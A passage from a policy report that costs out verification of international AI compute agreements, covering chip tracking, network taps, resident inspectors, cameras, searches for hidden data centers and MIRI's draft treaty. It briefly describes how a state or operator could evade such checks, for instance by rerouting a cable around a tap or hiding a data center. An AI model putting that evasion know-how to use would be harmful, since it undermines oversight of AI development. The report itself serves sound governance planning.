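The schedule is uncertain too. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready to add to existing chips in less than two years. Petrie and Aarne estimate 2–4 years if the device fits easily into current servers. Otherwise, chip designers would have to include it in future products.

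#### New chip designs

Building the processor into the AI chip gives it better access to the chip's activity and makes tampering harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take 1–4 years. Based on Epoch AI's data, they expect older chips to remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7–3.9 years after that.

A limit on AI compute could lengthen that wait. Old chips quickly lose importance because companies buy so many new ones, and Petrie and Aarne note that slower growth would delay this. If an agreement restricted new chips, the old ones would remain a large share of the total for longer, and the verifier would have to monitor them some other way or pay to replace them.

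### Replacing a tenth of the chips, or adding a device to each

If 10% of the world's 20 million AI chips were too insecure to verify, 2 million might have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing 4 million H100s, which would cost $120 billion at the 2023 price of $30,000 each. The table uses $50,000 per chip, the price implied by the IAPS estimate for inspections.

| Option | Calculation | Capital cost |
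|---|---|---|
| Replace 10%, counting the full price | 2 million × $50,000 | $100 billion |
| Replace 10% two years early | 2 million × $50,000 × 2/5 | $40 billion |
| Add a device to every chip, at 1–2% of its price | 20 million × $500–1,000 | $10–20 billion |
| Add a device to every chip, at 5% of its price | 20 million × $2,500 | $50 billion |
| Add a device only to the insecure 10%, at 1–2% | 2 million × $500–1,000 | $1–2 billion |

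The $40 billion figure is fairer than $100 billion because owners would have replaced the chips anyway. If a chip lasts five years and its owner gives it up two years early, the loss is two-fifths of its price. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per chip, the cost would be $24 billion.

Replacing a tenth of the chips two years early costs the same as adding a $2,000 device to all 20 million. If the devices cost less than that, adding them is cheaper, before counting installation. At half an hour per chip and $170 an hour, installation would add $1.7 billion. Taking every chip offline for a day would cost another $5–8 billion, based on the earlier estimates of what a group of 256 chips earns. Operators could avoid much of that downtime cost by installing the devices during planned maintenance.

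Performance losses could change the result. If a device slowed each of 20 million chips by 1%, the lost capacity would equal that of 200,000 chips, which would cost $10 billion to buy. With a 3% slowdown, the loss would equal 600,000 chips, or $30 billion.

Replacement also takes time. If the industry makes 10 million AI chips a year, 2 million replacements would take up more than ten weeks of its output. Replacement also can't start until a secure design is on sale.

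### Limits on the links between chips

A cheaper way to restrict old chips is to limit the data flowing between groups of them, as Scher and Thiergart propose. In their example, 128 chips keep their fast connections to each other but have only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection is enough for answering users but not for a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code.

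The cost is lost capacity, because chips in different groups could no longer work together on lawful training or other large jobs. Even answering questions can involve more than one group, because operators often use some chips to read a user's input and others to write the answer, with fast links between them. MIRI says that operators could fit both into a smaller group. But if the new arrangement made 20 million chips less efficient by a hypothetical 5%, the loss would equal a million chips, or $50 billion.

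Loading models would also take longer. A one-terabyte model would take 2.2 hours to arrive over an outside connection of 1 gigabit a second. A group that loaded a new model every week and sat idle during each transfer would lose 1.3% of its time, though it could avoid this by loading the model in the background.

A slower connection makes the limit more secure but also more inconvenient. A connection fast enough for ordinary use might also allow some forbidden training. MIRI notes that training can work over much slower links if the developer accepts a somewhat worse model. The verifier could make such training harder by having operators erase the chips' memory regularly. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its drives. Erasing the working memory for half an hour each week would use 0.3% of the chips' time, and including the drives,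 at five hours a week, would use 3%.

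## Monitoring staff

The equipment described so far needs people to install it, monitor it and follow up on its alarms. Most published estimates leave out the cost of these staff. Cankaya's figures for network taps, for example, cover only the parts.

### The jobs and who mentions them

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the most complete outline of a verification body. Its draft treaty, written at MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with a technical body of seven divisions. Two would track chips and check how operators use them. The others would control research, combine information from different sources, carry out technical reviews, handle legal questions, and manage money and administration. The paper gives no staffing estimate for any division.

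Most other proposals describe methods, so readers have to infer the jobs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* covers satellite images, energy use, customs records and bank transactions, but leaves the structure of the agency to future research. All of these methods would need analysts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and also leave staffing for later. Harack and colleagues add an "assessor", who examines code, data and models in a tightly controlled facility and judges whether they comply.

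| Job | Who includes it | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting inspectors | All of these authors | Yes, from IAPS and CNAS |
| Resident monitors or guards | Scher and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Cankaya | None |
| Analysts of satellite, trade, power and financial data | *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Andersson Sundén and colleagues | None |
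| Chip and network engineers | Scher and colleagues, Cankaya | Only for developing equipment |
| Assessors of code and models | Harack and colleagues | None |
| Investigators of failed checks | Cankaya, without details | None |
| Lawyers and administrators | Scher and colleagues | Partly, in CBO's estimate for the Chip Security Act |

The verifier would need investigators to find out why checks fail. Cankaya points out that a failed check could mean either that the operator cheated or that a machine broke. If the verifier treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. If one chip in a thousand gave an unclear result each month, failed location checks alone could occupy about 70 people.

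Verification would also require lawyers. Harack and colleagues note that the verification protocol of START, a 1991 nuclear treaty, was 500 pages long. An AI agreement would need people to negotiate a similar document, apply it to thousands of visits, and revise it as chips change.

### What one employee costs

CBO published two estimates for BIS staff in 2026. The estimate for the Chip Security Act uses an average of $240,000 per person a year. *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026), which covers H.R. 7003, uses about $390,000.

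H.R. 7003 would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts for export licensing and enforcement. BIS could recruit them from outside the competitive civil service and pay them like senior-level federal employees. The 25 experts would cost $9.75 million a year. CBO adds the cost of writing reports to Congress and rounds the total to $10 million a year from 2028. Dividing that total by 25 gives a figure of $400,000 per expert.

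Higher pay explains only part of the difference. The $240,000 covers compensation alone, while the $390,000 also includes operating expenses. CBO doesn't say how much of the $390,000 is for operating expenses, but the CNAS figure of $300,000 for the full cost of a BIS employee allows a rough estimate. If an ordinary employee has about $60,000 in expenses beyond compensation ($300,000 minus $240,000), and an expert has the same, the other $90,000 of the gap is extra pay. This split is approximate because the CNAS figure is from 2023 and comes from a different source.

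An inspectorate that budgeted $240,000 a year per person would need separate money for offices, computers and travel. Every 100 people would cost $24 million a year at that rate, or $39 million at the higher rate of $390,000 per person.

#### International pay

International inspectors earn less than these figures might suggest. The IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*, a job advertisement, lists a base salary of $71,335 and a cost-of-living payment of $35,382, or about $107,000 tax-free. The IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)* lists about $157,000, as does its *Senior Safeguards Analyst (State Declarations)(P5)*.

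These amounts are what the employee receives. The IAEA's own cost is higher, since it also helps with rent, school fees and moving expenses, and gives six weeks of leave. Even if benefits and overheads doubled the cost of the inspector who receives $107,000, the total would be about $213,000, still below CBO's lower figure.

The cost of inspectors depends on who employs them. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, recommends that near-term agreements rely on bilateral oversight by governments while states prepare an international inspectorate. Under bilateral oversight, the American inspectors would probably cost about as much as BIS staff, and China would pay for a second team.

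### Could a public body hire the engineers?

Checking a network tap for tampering requires rare skills, unlike counting chips. People with those skills can also work for chipmakers and AI companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares technical salaries at several employers, and the table adds the IAEA's. The other figures aren't specific to hardware engineers, so they are only a guide.

| Employer and job | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
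|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior technical staff | $52,000–109,000 | Base salary |
| IAEA, inspector or instrumentation engineer | $107,000–109,000 | Tax-free pay |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior technical staff | $126,000–175,000 | Base salary |
| IAEA, senior inspector or analyst | $157,000 | Tax-free pay |
| METR, a private organization that tests AI models, technical staff | $200,000–340,000 | Salary |
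| AI companies' European offices, senior technical staff | $241,000–422,000, with some above $724,000 | Salary without company shares |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior machine learning engineers even higher, at $500,000 to $3 million. They point out that nuclear and chemical inspectorates recruit from fields with few private employers, whereas companies would want to hire AI inspectors away.

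The IAEA's pay system would make this hard to prevent. The IAEA's advertisement *Instrumentation Engineer (P3)* offers the same base salary as its advertisement for an inspector, so the engineer gets no premium for technical skills. The agency can't raise the offer on its own, because the International Civil Service Commission sets its salaries, according to the IAEA's *Conditions of employment for professional staff*.

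Staffing can also fall short for reasons other than low pay. The EU AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, short of its goal of 140. According to reporting cited in *Regulating AI Agents*, the causes were slow hiring, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities. An international inspectorate would face the same pressure over nationality, perhaps more strongly, because each side would want its own experts to examine the equipment.

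But the extra money would be small if the body needed only a few dozen engineers. Fifty would cost about $20 million a year at $390,000 each, or $36 million at $724,000. States could afford that if they let engineers earn more than their managers. H.R. 7003 is an example of how a government might make such an exception, although a House committee had to approve a special bill for just 25 people.

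States could also lend engineers from their laboratories, or the inspectorate could hire outside companies. Borrowed engineers would still answer to their governments, and a company might also sell to the operators it was checking. Neither arrangement would immediately increase the number of qualified people. Cankaya was already appealing for people with networking, hardware and security experience in April 2026, when the work was mainly research.

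Keeping staff is another problem. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) requires new inspectors to spend six months in training, and several of the agency's advertisements offer three-year contracts. An inspector who left after one contract would have spent a sixth of it in training. The OPCW, which inspects chemical plants, limits employees to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it is already losing expertise as a result.

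### The cost of a post staffed day and night

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, as at the chip factories. They would cost $1.2 million a year at CBO's lower figure, or almost $2 million at its higher one. If everyone left after a three-year contract that began with six months of training, the post would need six employees.

The $1.2 million would also pay for 400 export audits at $3,000 each, more than one a day, or 32 visits by a four-person treaty team at $37,000 each. Continuous presence at a site is therefore worth its price only if it reveals things that frequent visits would miss.

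Resident inspectors don't always monitor a site around the clock. According to Scher and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two at each commercial nuclear power plant, too few to cover every shift. By contrast, Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe 30 American inspectors who, under a 1987 treaty, lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left.

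The table prices each arrangement at $240,000 per person, except for the visits, which use the $37,000 price.

| Arrangement at each site | Annual cost per site | 99 sites | 470 sites | 1,900 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six visits a year by a treaty team | $0.2 million | $22 million | $104 million | $422 million |
| Two resident inspectors | $0.5 million | $48 million | $226 million | $912 million |
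| One person at all times | $1.2 million | $119 million | $564 million | $2.3 billion |
| Two people at all times | $2.4 million | $238 million | $1.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| A team the size of Votkinsk's | $7.2 million | $713 million | $3.4 billion | $13.7 billion |

Two inspectors at a time may be more realistic than one. Cankaya expects operators to want inspectors from different backgrounds who watch each other. Scher and colleagues would require both American and Chinese inspectors to be at the site and approve any training run above their monitoring threshold.

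The number of employees needed could be as much of an obstacle as the cost. Keeping one person at each site at all times would take about 500 employees for 99 sites and 9,500 for 1,900 sites. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors.

Continuous presence at small sites is expensive relative to the value of the chips. Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a guard post for them would cost more than twice that every year. The draft treaty avoids this by letting the technical body require states to move their chips into fewer buildings. Going from 1,900 sites to 470 would save $1.7 billion a year on single-person posts, not counting the cost of the moves and the new space.

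### Why some authors want people on site

Scher and colleagues call for continuous verification at declared sites, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. They think current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners get around remote monitoring. Until better protection exists, they see continuous on-site monitoring and switching the chips off as the only two options. They expect secure hardware to take another two to five years to develop, and more time to reach the chips in use.

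Cankaya is more pessimistic about the hardware. He doubts that seals or tamper-resistant chips will provide full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. Such a state could buy the same seals and practice on them in secret until it could open one without leaving a trace. He therefore wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables to the taps, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch.

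Random visits are enough to check a chip registry, while network taps and secure clusters need constant monitoring. If an operator removes 5,000 chips, they will probably still be missing when inspectors arrive two months later. But an operator could reroute a cable around a network tap, run a forbidden job for a week, and put the cable back, and a later visit might reveal nothing.

Repairs are another reason to have inspectors on site. Harack and colleagues suggest inspecting hardware again after the operator has worked on it. At the 0.45% replacement rate from the US supercomputing center, Colossus 1 would replace about 900 of its 200,000 chips a year, or two or three a day, so inspectors would need to be on site almost every day. A site with 10,000 chips would replace about one a week, and inspectors could check a month's repairs in one visit.

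Harack and colleagues favor a full inspection at the start, new inspections after repairs or when the verifier is suspicious, and random visits, rather than permanent staff everywhere. They consider this feasible with "a reasonable number of inspectors", but don't give the number. They say that inspecting every chip frequently would be infeasible.

### Cameras and software instead of people

Even Cankaya's design allows cameras and sensors instead of guards, and he wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible. Scher and Thiergart think that a data center's existing fences and cameras, if both sides could monitor them, would probably be enough to prevent chip theft. The inspectorate could also install its own cameras so that it wouldn't have to trust the operator's video.

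Existing inspectorates rely on remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international institutions use it eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Keeping one person at all times at each of the more than 1,300 facilities where the IAEA works would take at least 6,500 employees.

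This is good evidence that an inspectorate doesn't need permanent guards at most sites, but weaker evidence about how many guards a camera replaces, because the IAEA never had a guard at every facility. Nuclear material also often sits untouched for months, while technicians work in a large data center every day. Software would therefore have to distinguish ordinary repairs from tampering, and people would have to check the doubtful cases.

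If one person in a control room can handle the alarms from 20 sites, monitoring 470 sites would take 24 posts and cost $29 million a year, compared with $564 million for a person at each site. But each alarm that control room staff couldn't explain might require a $37,000 visit. About 31 such visits per site per year would cancel the savings from using cameras. With one visit per site per month, cameras would still save more than half the cost of on-site staff.

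A guard could respond faster than a visiting team, but the difference may not matter much. An unarmed inspector can't stop a government from taking over a data center and, like a camera, can only report it. Cankaya assumes that a state inside an agreement wants to cheat without anyone noticing. If so, a recording of the tampering, or a sudden loss of the camera feed, could be enough to deter cheating.

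Checking what the chips have computed is harder to do without software. Cankaya expects verifiers to screen millions of jobs a day, even with sparse sampling. If a person spent five minutes on each of one million jobs a day, the work would take about 17,000 employees and cost more than $4 billion a year. People could review only the few jobs that software had flagged.

The cheapest arrangement probably combines these methods. Keeping one person at each of the 99 largest sites at all times would cost $119 million a year. Control rooms for another 370 sites would add $23 million, and visiting each of those sites four times a year would add $55 million. The total would be about $200 million, roughly a third of the cost of a guard post at every site, if cameras at the smaller sites rarely raise false alarms.

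## Adding up the costs, and the assumptions that change the total

These prices add up to about $150 million a year for an agreement that only tracks where chips are, $1.2–6.1 billion for one that limits large training runs, and $6–12 billion for a near-halt to AI development. These totals are this report's own illustration. The prices come from several sources, but most of the quantities are assumptions.

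The illustration assumes 20 million AI chips at 200 sites. At $50,000 each, the chips cost $1 trillion. Twenty million physical chips correspond to about 40 million H100-equivalents, the estimate for December 2026.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) allows a rough check on the $1 trillion. It estimates that building a one-gigawatt AI data center on Earth costs $35–60 billion, including $12–20 billion for computing hardware. At the density of the world's five largest sites, a gigawatt holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so the world's 40 million would have cost $1.3–2.2 trillion with their buildings, or $0.4–0.7 trillion for the computing hardware alone. Cankaya's percentages for network taps apply to the cost of the whole data center, so taps could cost up to twice as much as in this illustration.

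The assumption of 200 sites is optimistic. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. If the rest is in sites of 10–50 megawatts, the 200 largest sites would hold only 50–60%. An agreement that covered 200 sites would have to leave out the other sites or make their owners move the chips to covered ones.

### The basic total

The inspection price comes from the IAPS estimate, the tap prices from Cankaya, and the staff cost from CBO's figure of $240,000 per employee.

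| Item | One-time cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections | – | $50 million |
| Edge taps, at 0.01% of hardware cost | $100 million | $20 million |
| Taps inside the data center, at 0.2–1.5% | $2–15 billion | $0.4–3 billion |
| Two posts staffed day and night at each of 200 sites | – | $480 million |
| Total | $2.1–15.1 billion | $0.95–3.55 billion |

The annual column spreads the one-time costs over five years. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, and operators may want new taps when they replace the chips and the network around them. The calculation ignores interest, which at 5% a year would add about 15% to the equipment costs.

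The $50 million for inspections comes from scaling up the IAPS price by the number of chips. Calculating by sites instead gives a similar total of $44 million, for six visits a year to 200 sites at $37,000 per visit by a treaty team. The posts would cost almost ten times as much as inspections because they require 2,000 employees.

### How the threshold determines the number of sites

The strictest detailed proposal is MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Chips count as together if they are in the same place or connected by a link faster than 25 gigabits a second. A single Nvidia NVL72 rack exceeds the 16 H100-equivalent limit.

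The two kinds of threshold are connected, because a smaller cluster takes longer to do the same training:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations, but only 15 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22. A small hidden cluster could therefore quickly break the monitoring rule but not the ban.

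Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The table shows how much difference the higher limit makes. Its data center counts are worldwide estimates from a 2023 industry survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and include data centers without AI chips.

| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Data centers at least this large | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
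|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 335–1,325 | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100 | 10,000–30,000 | 8 months | 640 years |
| 16 | Unknown | 4 years | 4,000 years |

Under the higher limit, a verifier could concentrate on sites with around 100,000 chips, which would need almost eight months to exceed it. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit in less than a month.

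Nobody knows how many sites have more than 16 H100-equivalents. Suppose there are 1,900 sites of 10 megawatts or more, and another 1% of the world's chips, or 200,000, are in 5,000 clusters of 40 chips each. Keeping two people at each of the 6,900 sites day and night would cost $16.6 billion a year, compared with $480 million for 200 sites. Almost three-quarters of the $16.6 billion would be spent on the small clusters, which hold 1% of the chips.

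MIRI's threshold has changed. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gave a limit of eight H100-equivalents, half the later figure. He expected most owners to obey a law requiring them to report their chips, but thought one country would find it hard to confirm that another was enforcing such a law.

### Moving chips into fewer buildings

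States could avoid guarding thousands of small clusters by moving the chips into declared facilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's proposal on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give states 120 days to list and move their chips.

The main cost is probably data center space. In the estimate for a one-gigawatt data center, everything except the computing hardware costs $23–40 billion. A gigawatt can power about a million H100s, so new space would cost $23,000–40,000 per chip. If the building and its power equipment last 15 years, that comes to $1,500–2,700 per chip per year.

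Two guard posts cost $2.4 million a year per site. Moving the chips is therefore cheaper than guarding them if the site has fewer than about 900–1,600 chips. At larger sites, guarding the chips is cheaper unless another data center already has spare space and power.

New space for the 5,000 small clusters would cost $4.6–8 billion, or $0.3–0.5 billion a year, whereas guarding them where they are would cost $12 billion a year. But reducing the remaining 1,900 sites to 200 could mean moving about 10 million chips. New space for those chips would cost $15–27 billion a year, while needing fewer guards would save only $4.1 billion. The near-halt total therefore assumes that states move the small clusters and guard all 1,900 larger sites.

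Moving chips would be easier for large companies, which could shift them between their own buildings. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. A university with 40 chips would have to rent space elsewhere or sell them.

The 120-day deadline could also be expensive. If a chip costs $50,000 and lasts five years, each year of use is worth about $10,000, so leaving 200,000 chips in storage while builders finish the new space would cost about $170 million a month.

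### Searching for undeclared sites

A search would start with records. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA gathers them on nuclear programs. The agency's software collects news reports, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the results and correcting the labels. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without waiting for a treaty.

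*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, suggests adding company ownership, equipment purchases, building permits, job advertisements and electricity use. It says the project would need many people and significant funding, but gives no amount.

If the verifier employed 100 analysts at $240,000–390,000 each per year, they would cost $24–39 million a year. If each analyst spent up to an hour of an eight-hour day maintaining the database, that work would cost no more than about $5 million a year. They would spend the rest of their time investigating leads.

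Some leads would require a visit. The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If ten countries each received the maximum, 200 visits by a treaty team would cost $7 million a year. Inspecting every known data center above 10 megawatts once every five years would add $2–10 million a year. The whole search would then cost $34–56 million a year.

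Smaller sites cost much more to find because they look ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual for a building of its size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. They cite a test in which software searching satellite images for data centers found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample.

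Inspectors would then have to visit more buildings. The table gives the cost of visiting each candidate once, with either a local inspector at $3,000 or a treaty team at $37,000.

| What inspectors visit | Number | Local inspectors | Treaty teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers above 10 megawatts | 335–1,325 | $1–4 million | $12–49 million |
| Data centers above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000–30,000 | $30–90 million | $0.4–1.1 billion |
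| Any commercial building that uses as much power as 100 H100s | At least 1 million | At least $3 billion | At least $37 billion |

No inspectorate would visit a million buildings, so a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of this size without some way to narrow down the list. The illustration for the near-halt includes the same analysts and challenge inspections, plus a yearly visit by a treaty team to every data center above 0.1 megawatts. That comes to about $0.4–1.2 billion a year.

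Even with more spending, the verifier might not find a large site that a government had hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible but much harder to build secretly than other kinds of hidden data center. Compared with an underwater site, an underground one would be easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the construction as mining, but it might be easier to detect once finished. A normal data center of that size would cost about $3.5–6 billion, so only a government or a very large company could afford to build and hide one.

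Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips could not be traced to an owner, which gives an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Intelligence agencies would do much of the searching for such a cluster, but their costs are secret and the totals leave them out.

### Totals for three agreements

The table combines the basic costs, the cost of the search, and several items from earlier estimates. All figures are in millions of dollars a year, with equipment costs spread over five years and building costs over 15.

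| | Location only | Limits on large training runs | Near-halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspections | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Registry, location checks and factory posts | 54 | 54 | 60–77 |
| Search for undeclared sites | 34–56 | 34–56 | 400–1,160 |
| Two posts at each site | – | 480 | 4,560 |
| Interviews with researchers | – | – | 11–109 |
| Subtotal for staff and visits | About 140–160 | About 620–640 | About 5,100–6,000 |
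| Edge taps | – | 20 | 20 |
| Taps inside data centers | – | 400–3,000 | 400–3,000 |
| Secure clusters for recomputation | – | 190–430 | 190–430 |
| Enclosures | – | 0–2,000 | 0–2,000 |
| Space for chips from small clusters | – | – | 300–530 |
| Total | About 140–160 | About 1,200–6,100 | About 6,000–11,900 |

#### An agreement that only tracks chips

Each side would run its own servers for location checks. Following up on unclear results would cost $20 million a year, and 20 posts at chip factories would cost $30 million. Scher estimates that only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. Twenty posts would be plenty to cover those factories, but an agreement would probably also have to cover factories that package the chips or make their memory.

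If limited to 200 sites, this agreement would miss 40–50% of the world's AI compute. Making six visits a year to all 1,900 sites would raise the total cost to about $0.5 billion, and the visits would still not show what the chips were computing.

#### An agreement that limits large training runs

At each of the 200 sites, this agreement would add taps, permanent staff, and three racks of trusted chips for rerunning samples of the work. The high end includes sheet-metal enclosures at 1% of the hardware's price, the upper limit of MIRI's estimate. Without the enclosures and with the cheapest internal taps, the total would be about $1.2 billion.

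Operators would have to spend $3–27 billion on equipment at the start, which the annual figures spread over five years. If the equipment lasted only three years, the annual total would rise to $1.6–9.7 billion.

#### A near-halt

Under MIRI's proposal, the verifier would also have to check that researchers weren't developing better training methods. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If interviewing each one took two staff days a year, the interviews would cost $11 million a year for 5,000 researchers and $109 million for 50,000. That doesn't include tracking where the researchers work or placing auditors in their organizations, both of which the proposal allows.

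Even at the high end, more than a third of the near-halt total goes to staffed posts at 1,900 sites. The draft lets the verifier choose its methods, so cameras could replace many of these people. The verifier could also limit the data flowing between groups of chips, which might make deeper taps unnecessary. But Scher and Thiergart warn that such limits might block image generation and other services that send a lot of data.

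#### What the totals leave out

The totals exclude the operators' staff time, most of the verifier's lawyers and managers, and computing capacity lost to the checks. The lost capacity could be the largest of these costs. If the equipment made all 20 million chips 1% less productive, the loss would be worth about $2 billion a year, more than the low estimate for the agreement that limits training.

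There seems to be no published estimate for a whole verification system to compare with these totals. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China, as the first members of its council, would set and pay the budget. The version on the book's website would divide the cost among all member states, using a scale based on United Nations contributions. Neither version gives an amount. The IAPS, CNAS and CBO estimates each cover one program, and CBO's estimate of $2.4 million a year for the Chip Security Act is less than 2% of the lowest total.

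### Which assumptions change the total most

The next table starts from the low estimate for limiting large training runs, $1.2 billion a year, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Change | Added annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold | 1,900 sites instead of 200 | $4.1 billion |
| | 6,900 sites, with no chips moved | $16 billion |
| Opponent's resources | Deeper taps, enclosures, and a secure processor beside every chip | $6.6–8.6 billion |
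| Time of installation | Fitting devices to working data centers instead of during construction | $1.3–4.3 billion |
| Growth in the chip stock | One year of growth at 2.6 times a year | Up to $0.7 billion |
| | Two years of growth at that rate | Up to $2.4 billion |
| Search for undeclared sites | Visiting data centers down to 0.1 megawatts | $0.4–1.1 billion |
| Distrust between the parties | A second set of taps | $0.4 billion |
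| Detection probability and speed | 99% within three months instead of 95% within six | $0.1–0.2 billion |

The order in the middle of the table depends on how much each assumption changes. The difference between the top and the bottom is more reliable, because even the smaller change in the threshold adds at least 20 times as much to the total as the stricter detection target does.

**Monitoring threshold.** The figures include only the cost of the extra guards. Giving each of the 1,900 sites its own secure clusters, instead of having sites share them, would add another $1.6–3.7 billion a year.

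The total depends partly on the opponent's resources. A company that wants to hide a few jobs might not be able to defeat ordinary seals and cameras, but a government might, so the verifier would want several independent checks. Deeper taps would add $2.6 billion a year, enclosures up to $2 billion, and secure processors $2–4 billion at the price Petrie and Aarne suggest. Some checks may be impractical at any price. Baker and colleagues say tapping the links between a chip and its memory would be very difficult, partly because those links carry terabytes a second.

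**Time of installation.** Fitting splitters to every link between groups of chips would cost about $1.7 billion in labor, and taking every chip offline for a day would cost $5–8 billion. Together they add $1.3–1.9 billion a year. Deeper taps would increase the cost difference between old buildings and those designed for verification by another $2.4 billion, because Cankaya estimates they would cost about 1.5% of a data center's price in an old building but only 0.3% in one designed for them.

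Some operators still have time to plan for this. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* shows that 20 of the 96 large sites Epoch AI was tracking on November 18, 2026, were under construction. An agreement could require taps in new buildings first and accept weaker checks in old ones until their owners replaced the equipment.

**Growth in the chip stock.** The cost of taps rises with the number of chips. The table uses the growth in computing power that Li found, which overstates growth in the number of chips because each new generation is more powerful. An agreement that restricted new chips would also slow this growth. Staffing costs would hardly change if companies put the additional chips in existing sites, but would rise if companies built hundreds of new sites.

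**Search for undeclared sites.** This assumption could move to the top of the table if the verifier had to check ordinary commercial buildings, because even the cheapest visits would cost at least $3 billion per round. Good factory tracking would reduce the need to repeat the search.

**Distrust between the parties.** In Cankaya's proposal, both the operator and the verifier supply computers for recomputation, so the basic design already includes some duplicate equipment. If distrust led the parties to install a second set of taps as well, that would add $0.4 billion a year, or about $3 billion with deeper taps. Optical splitters on the verifier's taps could avoid most of this cost.

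**Detection probability and speed.** The stricter target triples the number of random visits, which adds about $100 million a year. A verifier that already has permanent staff and taps might not need the extra visits. For training runs, a verifier might also want to detect false records that make up 1% of the work instead of 5%. In the earlier example of a run on 100,000 chips, this would require 7,200 more chips for recomputation, costing about $70 million a year.

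### Why the threshold falls over time

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. The monitoring threshold would have to fall just as fast to maintain the same control over what developers can build.

An agreement that started by monitoring sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to cover sites of about 1,100 after two years, 120 after four, and 14 after six. Based on the counts from the 2023 survey, the number of data centers large enough to need checking would grow about 23- to 30-fold in a little over four years. Many of them wouldn't have AI chips, but the verifier would have to confirm that.

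Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After a similar advance, the verifier would have to lower a threshold of 10,000 chips to about 1,400 before it could hire more inspectors.

Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. If ten sites with 1,000 chips each can do the work of one site with 10,000, the verifier has to monitor all ten. MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are linked by fast connections, but training that needs only slow connections could avoid this rule. The draft therefore also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, which makes it harder for small clusters to contribute to training a large model.

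Better hardware has a similar effect, because the same compute needs less space and power each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the threshold falls. Known chips can still be monitored one by one, though at a higher total cost.

This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as compute. Interviewing 50,000 researchers would cost about as much each year as two posts at 45 data centers, so the interviews would be worth the money if they kept the threshold from falling. But Scher says that verifying a research ban looks "pretty hard" and calls it one of the plan's weak points. If the ban failed, states would have to choose between monitoring many more small sites and accepting that some of them could train dangerous models.

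## Comparison with the IAEA and CTBTO budgets

The bottom-up totals run from about $150 million a year for tracking chips to $12 billion for a near-halt to AI development. The budgets of existing inspectorates are a useful check on these totals because they cover the managers, laboratories and software that a list of visits and guard posts tends to leave out.

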